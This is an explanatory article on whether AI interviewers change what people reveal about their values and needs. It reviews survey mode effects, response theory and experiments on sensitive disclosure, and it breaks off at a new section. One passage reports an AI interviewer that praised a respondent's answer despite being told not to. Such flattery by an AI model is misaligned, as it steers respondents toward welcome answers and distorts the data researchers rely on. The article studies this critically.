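# Does an AI interviewer change what people reveal about their values and needs?

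## What an AI interviewer is, and how the way of asking can change an answer

An AI interviewer is a language model instructed to ask open questions and choose follow-ups based on the answers. Sociologists and economists have built such systems since about 2023, mostly as text chats, because they could provide some of the detail of a long interview at a cost closer to that of a questionnaire. AI companies now also use them to ask people what they hope for and need from AI. Like older survey methods, AI interviews have the problem that people answer the same question differently depending on who or what asks it.

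Suppose a woman is asked, "What do you want AI to do for you?" If a person asks her face to face, she might mention help with work emails and leave out her late-night chats with AI about her marriage. On a web form, she might type "save me time" and move on, since nobody will ask what she would do with the time. An AI interviewer would ask, and she might then explain that her father is ill and that she wants her evenings free for him. She might also criticize AI less because an AI is asking, or form a wish she did not have before the interview. Her three answers would differ in length and in what she left out, and possibly in what she believed by the end.

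### From interview guide to coded transcript

Most of these systems are modeled on the semi-structured interview. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on one such system, describes this format as one in which the interviewer works from a prepared topic guide, adapts follow-up questions to the answers, and takes care not to introduce assumptions.

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform in which the researcher starts by dividing an interview guide into themes and writing a few main questions for each. Every respondent gets the main questions. The researcher can also add sample probes under each question. A probe is a follow-up question that asks for more detail, reasons or an example. The probes are only samples because the useful follow-up depends on what the person has just said.

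An AI interviewer gets its instructions from a system prompt, a text the model receives before the conversation that governs its behavior throughout. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 that it was a survey interviewer named InterviewGPT and gave it rules from handbooks on human interviewing, including one against suggesting possible answers to respondents. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) used a one-paragraph prompt with instructions to probe for specific reasons, find out how strongly the person holds the view, ask one thing at a time and stop after three follow-ups.

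Then the first main question appears in the chat window and the person types an answer. The interviewer can respond to that answer, which a form cannot do. In the AInterviewer platform, one component, itself a language model, decides whether the person has refused the question, whether there have been enough follow-ups, and whether an earlier answer already covered the next main question. If the topic needs more, a second component uses the transcript and the sample probes to write a new question. A third can reword a main question to fit what the person has said before. The woman who typed "save me time" would probably be asked what she would do with that time, then perhaps another follow-up, then the next question in the guide. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) uses a single model for all of these tasks, which keeps the system simple and quick to adapt to a new topic.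 Dividing the tasks gives the researcher more control over wording and order.

The interviewer closes the conversation when it reaches the end of its guide. In one version of the experiment by Austin and colleagues, it ended by asking the person to sum up on a seven-point scale, now that they had thought the matter through.

After the interviews, the transcripts have to be turned into findings. When there are thousands of them, a language model usually does the first pass, sorting passages under themes and picking out quotations for researchers to check. This step can also change how an answer is reported. Human coders can also judge the same answer differently. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) had two people rate how specific each answer was on a five-point scale. The two gave the same score to only 53 percent of answers, though they were within a point of each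 other on 94 percent.

AI interviewers can also malfunction. On the first day of the same study, the AI interviewer repeated questions and, in one conversation, produced long passages unrelated to the interview. The researchers discarded all four AI interviews from that day. In the study by Wuttke and colleagues, the model asked good follow-up questions in internal tests but often failed to ask them in the real interviews. The researchers take this as a warning that small changes to a prompt can have side effects. The term "AI interviewer" therefore covers systems that can question people quite differently, even when they are built on the same model.

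### Mode effects and selection effects

Survey researchers call the way a question is asked and answered its mode. Modes include face-to-face interviews, telephone interviews, web forms and chats with an AI. An important distinction is between modes with an interviewer and self-administered modes, in which people answer on paper or a screen and no interviewer hears the answers. In one self-administered mode, audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI), a person hears recorded questions on headphones and answers privately on a device.

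An AI interviewer doesn't fit neatly on either side of that line. No human hears the answer as the person gives it, but the system replies, keeps track of what was said and asks for reasons. Experiments are needed to test whether that is enough to produce social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone who can notice and judge.

A mode effect is a difference in the same people's answers caused by the mode. A selection effect is a difference in results that arises because different people take part in each mode. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, give the example of a study of education and internet use. People probably report both in much the same way in any mode, but heavy internet users and better-educated people are more likely to choose the web survey, so the web results still look different.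 A company that invites its own users to chat with its own AI about their hopes for AI should expect a large selection effect. The terms can be misleading because their use varies. Buelens and van den Brakel (2013), in *Measurement error calibration in mixed-mode sample surveys*, use "mode effect" for both kinds of difference together.

Randomly assigning people to interview modes deals with selection, but it does not show which part of the mode caused any difference in answers. Guven and colleagues put human and AI interviewers behind an identical chat window, with the respondent in the next room, so that typing and layout could not explain any difference. But respondents knew which kind of interviewer they had, and the two kinds asked different follow-ups. The researchers point out that this knowledge alone may have led people to disclose more or less.

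### Disclosure, candour and accuracy

People who praise AI interviewers often say that respondents "open up" to them, which can mean greater disclosure, candour or accuracy. Disclosure is how much personal or sensitive information a person gives. Candour means not deliberately slanting an answer. Accuracy is how closely an answer matches the fact or settled view it is meant to report.

An interviewer can get a person to disclose more without getting a more candid or more accurate answer. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for three hours a day, according to the log on his phone, but believes it is four. When a human interviewer asks, he is a little embarrassed, so he knocks off an hour and says three. He enters four on a web form. He also tells an AI interviewer four, and goes on to describe his divorce and how quiet his flat is. He discloses by far the most to the AI interviewer, but his answer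 on the form is just as candid, and only the understated figure he gave the human interviewer matches the log.

The example is contrived, since two errors rarely cancel out exactly. But a longer transcript is evidence only of how much a person disclosed, and even someone shown to be more candid may still have the facts wrong.

### Where an interviewer can act on an answer

The standard account of how respondents answer questions comes from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau. In an early version, published in *Background Papers*, a volume by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, he divides answering into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. He shows how each can go wrong when someone asks whether you have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. You may take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before, merge two similar visits into one memory, or recall a visit but get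 its date wrong. You may also remember a visit correctly but leave it out because it is embarrassing.

An interviewer seems most useful for comprehension, because a person or a machine can clear up misunderstandings that a form cannot. Earlier questions also change how respondents understand a later one. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5 percent favoured it, compared with 27.5 percent after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because those questions led people to take it for an anti-inflation bill. A researcher can keep the order of questions constant on a form, but an AI interviewer writes its own follow-ups, so each respondent will have answered different questions before reaching the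 next main one.

At the retrieval stage, people recall only a sample of what they know or feel about a subject, and Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that this sample overrepresents whatever is easiest to recall. Every probe changes what is easy to recall. For example, "Can you give an example from work?" brings work to mind, so the answer to a summary question that follows will probably lean towards work.

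Judgement means weighing what has come to mind, and an earlier question can change how people weigh it. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War experiment in which 37 percent of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 percent when the interviewer first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made it a matter of fairness. Asking for reasons has a similar effect, since people start to look for a position they can defend.

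Candour depends on the last stage, response, when people fit their judgement to the options offered and may edit it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others, and acquiescence is the tendency to agree with any statement one is given. Buelens and van den Brakel cite several studies in which both were stronger with an interviewer present. A machine that does not judge might weaken them, but language models do judge answers, mostly favourably. Wuttke and colleagues instructed their AI interviewer not to say whether an answer was right or wrong, but it still told a respondent, "Your definition of politics is quite insightful." Human interviewers in that very small study more often erred by suggesting answers. Both praise and suggestions show respondents which answers would be welcome.

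The four stages explain memory errors better than social ones. Thirty years after his paper with Rasinski, Tourangeau (2018) conceded in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* that this line of work had neglected the motivational and social sources of error. Those sources are the most in dispute for AI interviewers.

### Writing the answer as a sum

Buelens and van den Brakel put the effect of mode into a formula, which in words is:

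recorded answer = true value + mode shift + random error

or y = u + b + e. The true value u belongs to the person, the shift b belongs to the mode, and e is different every time and averages out to zero. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain the random part with television. Someone who watches three hours a day may say two on one occasion and four on another, through poor recall or rounding. Now add a mode. If people talking to a human interviewer knock off half an hour on average, b is −0.5. Interviewing ten thousand of them will wash out e and leave b exactly where it was.

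Random assignment makes the average u the same in both groups, so subtracting the average answer in the human interviews from the average in the AI interviews cancels u and leaves b(AI) − b(human). This difference doesn't show which kind of interview is more accurate. If the gap is half an hour, the AI interviews may be right and the human ones too low, or the human ones may be right and the AI may have led people to exaggerate. Only an outside record, such as a log from the television, can settle which is right. If people choose their own mode, the gap also includes the difference in average u between the groups, which is the selection effect.

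One weakness is that b is the same for everybody in a given mode. Buelens and van den Brakel let it vary between known groups, such as age bands. But how much people shade their answers surely depends on what they have to hide, and somebody who watches no television can't under-report their viewing.

For visits to the doctor or hours of television, this fault can be repaired because u exists, since the person did make some number of visits. With "What do you want AI to do for you?", a person may have no single u. Zaller and Feldman looked at Americans who answered the same political questions twice in 1980, six months apart. Only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, when about 30 percent would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have conflicting considerations about most issues and answer from whichever ones are uppermost in their minds. They reject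 two earlier explanations. One was that many respondents had no opinion and picked at random to be polite. The other was that people have stable attitudes which vague questions measure badly, so that u exists but e is large. One man in a set of long interviews they cite could not decide whether government should guarantee incomes, because he thought most of the rich were undeserving but was also angry at welfare cheats.

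On this view, some answers involve preference construction, in which people form a view while answering rather than report one they already hold. Then b and u can no longer be separated, because the mode helps form the view being measured. Austin and colleagues found signs of this. People who ticked a box on immigration or tariffs and then explained themselves to an AI interviewer gave more polarised answers when asked the same question again. The researchers see no clear way to tell whether the quick answer or the considered one is the "true" attitude.

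Chew and colleagues offer a partial solution by allowing each person their own true value in tasks that call for subjective judgement, such as labelling hate speech. This accounts for disagreement between people but does little to account for one person giving conflicting answers. In every case, researchers can still show that answers differ between modes, but to show that one mode brings answers closer to the truth, they need a true value for comparison.

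### Why values and needs are hard to check

Researchers can check what people say about their drug use against a laboratory test, and what they say about their grades against university records. Even then, Kent Marquis warns in *Background Papers*, some study designs give the wrong size or even the wrong direction of the bias. No such record exists for values. Bond (2022), in *Ascertaining True Attitudes in Survey Research*, separates attitudes, which are about something in particular, from values, which are general moral orientations. This generality makes answers about values even harder to check, because almost any week of behaviour is compatible with "honesty matters to me".

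Needs are somewhat easier to check than values, since an observer can sometimes see, for example, that a person cannot fill in a benefits form. But people may not know what would help them, and may be ashamed of needing it.

Researchers rely on indirect signs that a stated preference is genuine. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: a genuine preference tends to stay stable over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what they choose. Checking for these signs works well for detecting answers that don't reflect a real preference. It works much less well when a person gives the same flattering account of themselves every time, which is the kind of answer that a change of interviewer might shift.

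This matters to AI developers because they use such answers to develop their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that what people tell its AI interviewer helps shape how it builds them. Developers more widely rely on preference data, which are the human choices, ratings or statements used to train or steer an AI system. If the way of asking has shifted those answers, a model trained on them will learn the shift too.

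## Why people might tell a machine more, less or something different

Researchers have at least six explanations for how a machine might change people's answers, and they disagree even about the direction of the change. Psychologists, economists and communication researchers developed most of these explanations before language models existed, for computer forms, tutoring programs and gambling experiments. The explanations apply to AI interviewers only if respondents treat an AI interviewer like those earlier machines.

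The theories differ on whether an AI interview should turn out more like a web form or more like a conversation with a person. It should resemble the form if people hold back because another person is watching, and the conversation if they respond to anything that talks to them as they would to a person.

### Less fear of judgement

The oldest theory is based on impression management, in which people adjust what they reveal to control how others see them. A machine has no opinion of the respondent, so there is nobody to impress. People should therefore disclose more to an AI interviewer than to a human one and shade their answers less, but they should be no more candid than on a form.

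Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, list feelings that might lead people to disclose more on a computer, among them a sense of invulnerability to criticism, an "illusion of privacy" and the impression that answers disappear into the computer. They pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994 and found that people disclosed 0.62 standard deviations more on a computer than in face-to-face interviews, but only 0.20 more than on paper forms. The difference was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16). These results fit the theory that people disclose more when nobody is watching, except for the gap between computer and paper forms, since nobody watches a person fill in a paper form either.

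The gap also shrank over the years, from 0.63 in studies up to 1982 to much less in those from 1992 to 1994. Perhaps early respondents didn't know enough about computers to be careful. Weisband and Kiesler tested this by comparing students, who presumably knew computers better, with other adults, and found that the effect was no smaller among the students. Throughout, they measured how much people disclosed, not how accurate it was.

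*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes "mere presence", which is another person being in the room, from "mere belief", which is the respondent's thought that someone is taking in the answers at that moment. An older survey technique removes the belief but keeps the presence. The interviewer stays in the room while the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly that way, even though they know someone will read the sheet later. Gratch and colleagues varied only belief, using an animated interviewer on a screen. People who thought it was automated reported less impression management than people who thought a person was operating it. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) likewise found that people deferred to and appeased an interviewer more when it was labelled human than when it was labelled a computer.

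If people admitted embarrassing things on a form but hid them from an AI interviewer as often as from a human one, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### Lying to a machine costs less

People care less about how they look to a machine than to another person. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) worry that this could make people less honest, because the wish to look good also discourages cheating. In their experiment, people who earned money by reporting lucky coin tosses cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine rather than to a person.

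A small sum shows how one premise can lead to both results. Suppose a person gives a false answer whenever the gains exceed the costs:

I + G > S + D

A false answer can make a better impression or bring some other gain, such as money. It can also bring shame at perhaps being taken for a liar, and private discomfort at lying. With a machine, people have less to gain from a better impression and feel less of that shame, because both depend on somebody's opinion. The other gains and the private discomfort stay the same.

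Replacing a human interviewer with a machine makes answers more accurate when people lie only to win approval, but less accurate when they have some other reason to lie and shame was holding them back. For example, a heavy drinker might understate his drinking to win his doctor's approval. He would feel less shame about lying to a machine, but he would also have little approval to gain, so he might tell the truth. A student who is paid for each lucky toss she reports might be honest with an experimenter because she would be ashamed to lie to a person. With a machine, she would earn the same money for lying and feel less shame, so she might cheat.

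Interviews about hopes for AI rarely involve much money, but some respondents will see a chance to influence the product. Someone who wants a particular feature has a reason to overstate the need for it.

Media richness theory, by contrast, holds that people should lie more in person, because a voice and other human cues make a lie easier to put across. Maréchal and colleagues mention a diary study in which people reported being twice as likely to lie face to face as by email. But an email still goes to a person, so the study is weak evidence about machines. There would be better evidence against the idea that people feel freer to lie to a machine if they misreported equally often to a human and to a machine when they could gain by lying and nobody could check.

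### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others argued that people never treat a computer purely as an object. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) claims that people "mindlessly apply social rules" to computers without believing that computers have feelings. Reeves and Nass argued that people evolved to respond automatically to social cues because, for most of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive.

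One of these rules is that people are polite to those who ask about themselves. Reeves and Nass (1996) observe that if they phoned you to ask how you liked their book, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be harsher if someone else called. If this extends to machines, an AI interviewer brings back much of the shading of answers that a form removes, and it should get its most flattering answers when it asks about itself. Tourangeau (2001) discussed the implication for surveys, which is that even the wording of a text-based program could produce social desirability effects.

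The best-known test used a desktop computer as a tutor. It gave students twenty facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the tutor on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each group. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 on both machines.

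Heyselaar concludes that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. That may be right, but the participants were 23 on average, and *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that the effect has disappeared among adults aged 18 to 29 and persists among those aged 43 to 51. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) also failed to reproduce the result of *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) in a test with robots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should hold for chatbots, partly because they are new and partly because they give far more social cues than a desktop computer did. For example, a language model may thank people for their thoughts, whereas an earlier computer tutor called itself "this computer". Chatbots become less new every year, which weakens only the first of these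 reasons.

People are not very courteous to AI in everyday use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of users in 250,000 conversations and found 81.5 percent blunt and 5.6 percent polite. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness faded faster with an AI than with a person, though a human-like avatar slowed the decline. But people who are blunt with an AI may still shade their answers to it. Someone who types "fix this" all day might give the system a kinder rating when it asks how it is doing than they would give on a form.

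The politeness part of the theory can be tested on AI interviewers by repeating the old comparison with a model. If people rate the model the same when it asks about itself as when an unrelated form asks about it, that part of the theory does not hold for AI interviewers.

### A listener who responds

Other researchers see disclosure as an exchange. A person reveals something, the listener shows interest or reveals something in return, and the person then reveals more. On this theory, forms miss a great deal because the person gets no response.

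Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that whether people gave a computer intimate information depended on reciprocity (the computer offering information about itself) and on the order of the questions. Gratch and colleagues take the idea further, arguing that people answer a computer form more honestly because it is anonymous, but that the lack of rapport reduces this gain, and that an animated interviewer could provide both anonymity and rapport. If so, an AI interviewer that responds to the details of an answer should draw out more than a form. It might even draw out more than a human interviewer, if people find it as attentive and less threatening.

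Rapport could easily make people disclose more but less candidly, since they like to please a listener they have warmed to. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a more conversational chatbot elicited more disclosure but also slightly more social desirability bias. The topic may matter too. In a literature overview for a bachelor's thesis, *Talking Like a Human*, Chethan Kumar (2025) counts two studies in which a human-like style increased disclosure, on shopping and academic services, and two in which it reduced disclosure, on alcohol and personal finance.

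Longer answers to an AI interviewer are weak evidence for rapport, because people write more when they are asked more questions. A fairer test would ask everyone the same number of questions but tailor the follow-ups to earlier answers for only one of two groups. If both groups disclose the same amount, tailoring the follow-ups doesn't increase disclosure.

### Who will read the transcript

All the theories so far concern the interviewer, but respondents may be thinking of someone else who could learn what they said, such as an employer, the police or staff at the company that stores the conversation. If so, an AI interviewer run by a large company could feel less private than a stranger taking notes by hand, who will soon forget most of the conversation.

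Web surveys give some support to the idea that perceived privacy matters. *Measuring self-disclosure online* reports that reminding people about privacy changed how often they chose "I prefer not to say" on sensitive questions. *Privacy and self-disclosure online* (2006) found that what people were willing to give a website depended both on trust and perceived privacy in that situation and, separately, on their general attitude to privacy. A company can try to build trust by stating clearly who reads the transcripts, but that will not change the habits of people who guard their privacy everywhere.

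Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who respond socially to a computer are thinking of the person behind it. Everyone had the same interaction, but some were told they were dealing with a computer and others with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people who think they are using a computer respond to the computer itself. The sealed envelope also counts against a strong version of the audience theory, since people evidently hold back less from a future reader than from someone listening now.

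Neither result answers the question for a company's chatbot. The programmers in the experiment had written the software, whereas a company may also keep a permanent record under the respondent's account name. Heyselaar suggests that the politeness experiment may have failed because people today assume that all computers share data through the cloud. If so, participants who moved to the second machine may have thought the first would receive their ratings anyway, and been polite on both.

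The theory predicts that people's answers will depend mostly on who they are told will read them, and little on who or what interviews them. A test could vary the two separately, as Ma, Hancock and Naaman did with audience and the use of real names in *Anonymity, Intimacy and Self-Disclosure in Social Media*.

### Answers made in the asking

All five theories above assume that the respondent already has an answer and decides how much of it to give, but preference construction does not. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) uses a joke about three baseball umpires to distinguish three views of values. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to values being like body temperature, which people report with some error. The second calls them as they are, which corresponds to values being like the multiplication table, which people simply know. The third says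 "they ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to people forming their values when asked. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly favours the third view.

Much of that evidence comes from gambles. In an experiment on a Las Vegas casino floor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The safe one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when they chose between the two. But 87 percent of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

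If people had a settled preference, pricing and choosing should have given the same answer. Slovic suggests that people focus more on the amounts of money when asked for a price, and give more weight to the odds when asked to choose. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money, the share of these reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran an experiment to rule out thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work on preference reversals, including the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals still occurred. They later disappeared in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can arrive at stable preferences, but an interview about what they want from AI has none of those conditions.

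Simon et al. (2008) repeat a phrase from this literature, that preferences are more the product of architecture than of archaeology. Interviewers who ask different follow-ups should get the same answer if probing uncovers a value that was already there, and different answers if it helps to build the value. The finding that people's views became more polarised after an AI interview fits the idea that probing helps to build values, but it also fits people recalling how strongly they felt all along. Randomly varied probes that all led to the same answer would count against construction, especially if people still gave that answer some weeks later.

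### Predictions for four kinds of answer

Several of these theories could be true of one interview. Their predictions differ most clearly on criticism of the company that runs the interviewer. Less fear of judgement should bring more criticism, while politeness should bring less, because the questions are in effect about the machine itself. Human interviewers are not a neutral baseline, because people can be polite to them too. In *Evaluating the Acceptability of the Drink Less App*, some people apologised to the human interviewer before criticising an alcohol app or a health service web page, and people often praised the health service before criticising its page.

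The predictions below are for a company's AI interviewer compared with a human one, except where they mention a form.

| Theory | Embarrassing fact | Unpopular opinion | Vague personal need | Criticism of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less fear of judgement | More people admit it, about as many as on a form | More people state it | Little change unless the need is shameful | More criticism |
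| Lying costs less | More false denials if hiding the fact pays | Little change unless the answer could sway a decision | Overstated if that might get a feature built | Exaggerated or withheld, whichever pays |
| Computers as social actors | Fewer admit it than on a form, about as few as to a human | Softened, much as with a human | Described in presentable terms | Milder than on an unrelated form |
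| Rapport and reciprocity | More detail than on a form | More reasons than on a form | Much more detail than on a form | More detail than on a form, possibly in kinder words |
| Imagined audience | Fewer admit it if the company stores it under their name | Fewer state it if they expect the company to object | Little change unless the need is private | Less criticism if the company will read it, whoever asks |
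| Preference construction | Little change, since the fact is already fixed | Firmer or more extreme after probing | Depends heavily on which probes come up | Depends on the probes if the person had no settled complaint |

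## What changed when forms and computers replaced human interviewers

Survey researchers have been replacing human interviewers for decades, first with paper forms and later with recorded voices and web pages. Many randomly assigned people to different methods to compare them. The forms and machines didn't respond to answers with follow-up questions or thanks, so the experiments cover only part of what an AI interviewer changes. They show how people answer when no person is listening, and in a few cases the researchers could check the answers against the facts.

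### Removing the interviewer and removing the paper

When a computer questionnaire replaces an interview, no person hears the answer any more, and the answer also goes into a machine.

In *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996), Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith used a computer in every group and varied only the interviewer's role. They assigned more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, to one of three methods. In the first, an interviewer read the questions from a laptop and typed in the replies. In the second, people read the questions on the screen and typed their own answers. In the third, ACASI, they heard the questions through headphones and entered their own answers. More people admitted using illegal drugs when they answered without an interviewer asking the questions, especially with ACASI.

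Men and women also reported more similar numbers of sexual partners. This suggests better accuracy, because every partnership between a man and a woman adds one to the total for each sex, so the two averages should be close. But the questionnaire itself also influenced the answers, since people reported fewer partners when the answer options were mostly low numbers than when they were mostly high ones.

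In *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence* (1998), Charles Turner and colleagues gave 1,690 American males aged 15 to 19 either ACASI or a paper questionnaire. On the computer, 5.5 percent reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5 percent on paper. No interviewer heard the answers in either group, so this difference doesn't show that teenagers will tell a computer what they won't tell an interviewer. Perhaps the boys worried that somebody would see their answers on the paper, whereas the screen moved on after each question. The recorded voice may also have helped weak readers.

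Reviews that pool many experiments find a clear effect of removing the interviewer and a less certain effect of replacing paper with a computer. Weisband and Kiesler's earlier review pointed the same way. Wendy Richman and colleagues (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of Social Desirability Distortion*, pooled 61 studies and found that people shaded their answers to look better almost equally on computer and paper questionnaires overall. They shaded their answers less on a computer than in a face-to-face interview.

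Timo Gnambs and Kai Kaspar's *Disclosure of Sensitive Behaviors Across Self-Administered Survey Modes* (2015) pooled 460 comparisons of how many people admitted to things like drug use. More people did so on a computer than on paper, particularly for the most sensitive behaviours. Adding a recorded voice made no difference. But their *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* (2017) found no reliable difference between web and paper on scales that measure how far people present themselves in a good light.

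The two results are compatible if people worry about answering on paper mainly when an answer could get them into trouble. Few people would get into trouble over their values or their hopes for AI. Any gain in candour there should come mostly from having no human listener, so an AI interviewer should have little advantage over an ordinary form.

More recent work supports the emphasis on the interviewer. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright (2026), in *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that larger effects were more common when the modes differed in the interviewer's involvement. The same was true for sensitive questions, and when one group saw the questions and the other heard them. Because of that last finding, typed and spoken AI interviews may give different results. Berzelak and Vehovar, in *Mode effects on socially desirable responding in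 web surveys*, compared 89 questions across web, telephone and face-to-face versions of a survey on family life. They also found web answers less prone to social desirability bias, which they think accounts for much of the difference between the modes.

### Checking answers against records

The evidence so far concerns what people admit. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau (2008) tested whether people's answers also became more accurate. They asked recent graduates about flattering and unflattering parts of their time at university, such as honours and bad grades, and checked the answers against university records. The graduates were randomly assigned to answer a human interviewer by telephone, a recorded voice by telephone or a web questionnaire.

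Graduates admitted more on the web than to the interviewer, and their web answers matched the records more often. The recorded voice came in between on both. This is about the best evidence there is that privacy can improve accuracy as well as candour. The recorded voice could no more judge anyone than the web page could, so hearing a voice may be enough to bring back a little of the caution people feel with a person, although a recorded question is also harder to go back over than a written one.

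*Method Matters* (Cullen, 2020) describes a similar check in Brazil, where researchers compared what people said about risky sex with laboratory tests for sexually transmitted infections. People hid more when an interviewer asked the questions than when they used ACASI.

Checks like these are rare, and they all concern facts that people had an obvious reason to hide. For other topics, researchers usually compare the methods with each other and treat the one that produces the most admissions as the most accurate. Experiments on violence against women are useful for testing that assumption because they use several methods and their results disagree.

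### Partner violence in Senegal

Official records could not be used to check women's answers about violence. *Disclosure of Violence against Women and Girls in Senegal* (Peterman, Dione and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 24 countries in which only 7 percent of women who had experienced violence had reported it to a formal source such as the police or a clinic.

Peterman and colleagues surveyed 3,430 women and girls aged about 15 to 35 in rural Senegal. They assigned a third of the participants to a female interviewer and two thirds to ACASI for the last part of the survey, which asked about violence. The women using ACASI heard recorded questions in Wolof or Pular and touched a green circle for yes or a red square for no. An interviewer sat nearby but could not tell what they answered.

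Of the women interviewed face to face, 18.9 percent said a partner had ever used physical or sexual violence against them, compared with 26.2 percent of those who used audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI). ACASI raised reporting of partner violence by 4.9 percentage points for emotional violence, 7.0 for physical violence and 3.7 for sexual violence. For violence by other people, the increase ranged from 6 to 12 points. Interviewers had to make sure that nobody else could overhear, so fear of being overheard by a husband is probably not the main explanation. The researchers also checked whether crowded homes, interruptions or local attitudes to violence could explain the difference, and found that none of them did.

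Before starting, each woman in the ACASI group answered three easy test questions, such as whether Macky Sall was the president of Senegal. Women who failed, or who disliked the tablet, switched to an interviewer. They made up 16 percent of the group and were older and less educated on average. The researchers still counted them in the ACASI group, which preserves the randomized comparison but shrinks the measured difference. The estimated difference is 7.2 points for the whole group and 8.9 points for women who used the tablet.

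More women disclosed violence on the tablet, but the researchers learned less about each case than a human interviewer could have. They left out questions about how often the violence happened, and about who had committed it when it was not a partner, because the answer options would have been too complicated for the tablet. Women using ACASI were also more than twice as likely to refuse a question or say they didn't know, though this remained uncommon. An AI interviewer could in principle ask the omitted questions without a person listening, which is a large part of its appeal.

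The Senegal result is stronger than most. *'Dirty laundry is washed at home'*, by Peterman, Hidrobo and Dione, summarizes six earlier experiments in Africa and India. In those experiments, more women or girls reported violence with the private method on only about half of the measures.

### The list experiment

ACASI hides the answer from the interviewer, but the researchers can still see what each woman said. A list experiment hides it from the researchers too. They randomly divide people into two groups and read three harmless statements to one group. The other group hears the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "my husband hit me in the past year". People say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

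Suppose women shown three statements say that 1.4 are true on average, and women shown four say 1.6. The harmless statements should contribute 1.4 in both groups, so the extra 0.2 must come from the sensitive statement, which means about 20 percent of women have experienced the violence. Nobody can tell which women they are, unless someone says that all four statements are true or that none is. Researchers choose the harmless statements to make those answers unlikely.

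Cullen compared this method with face-to-face questions in Nigeria and Rwanda, and also with ACASI in Rwanda. To help people count, interviewers told them to hold a fist behind their back and straighten a finger for each true statement.

In Rwanda, 9.3 percent of women told an interviewer that their husband had pushed or thrown them against something in the past year, compared with 10.3 percent on a tablet (ACASI) and 20.6 percent with the list. Cullen concludes that women mostly feared someone finding out what they had said, and worried less about embarrassment in front of the interviewer. This supports the theory that people think about who will read the transcript, since a tablet answer still goes into a file. The men's answers fit a mixture of motives. Face to face, 13.3 percent admitted trying to limit their wife's contact with her family, compared with 32.6 percent with ACASI and 45.1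 percent with the list.

The Rwandan figures may be inaccurate for several reasons. Everyone had just completed a set of ACASI questions, which for the women were about violence by their husbands. Women who then spoke to an interviewer may have wanted to give consistent answers, which would shrink the gap between ACASI and the interview. Cullen also had the comparison group answer the harmless statements one by one instead of counting them. If people who count tend to end up too high, the estimate of violence will be too high. The list estimate of 20.6 percent is also imprecise. Its standard error is 3.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be 14 or 27 percent.

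In Nigeria, both groups heard their statements in the same way and said only how many were true. The list method put the share of women who had been slapped, pushed or shaken at 26.6 percent, compared with 19.2 percent face to face, a difference that was only marginally significant. The figures for forced sex by a husband were nearly the same, at 26.0 percent with the list and 28.1 percent face to face. Cullen suggests that forced sex by a husband was not very stigmatised there. The similar figures also offer some reassurance that the list method does not generally count too high, because that would have raised this figure too.

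The method may change which women seem to be at risk. In both countries, Cullen found signs that better-educated women reported more violence when asked directly but less through the list. A policy based on the direct answers could send help to the wrong women.

### When more reporting is not more accurate

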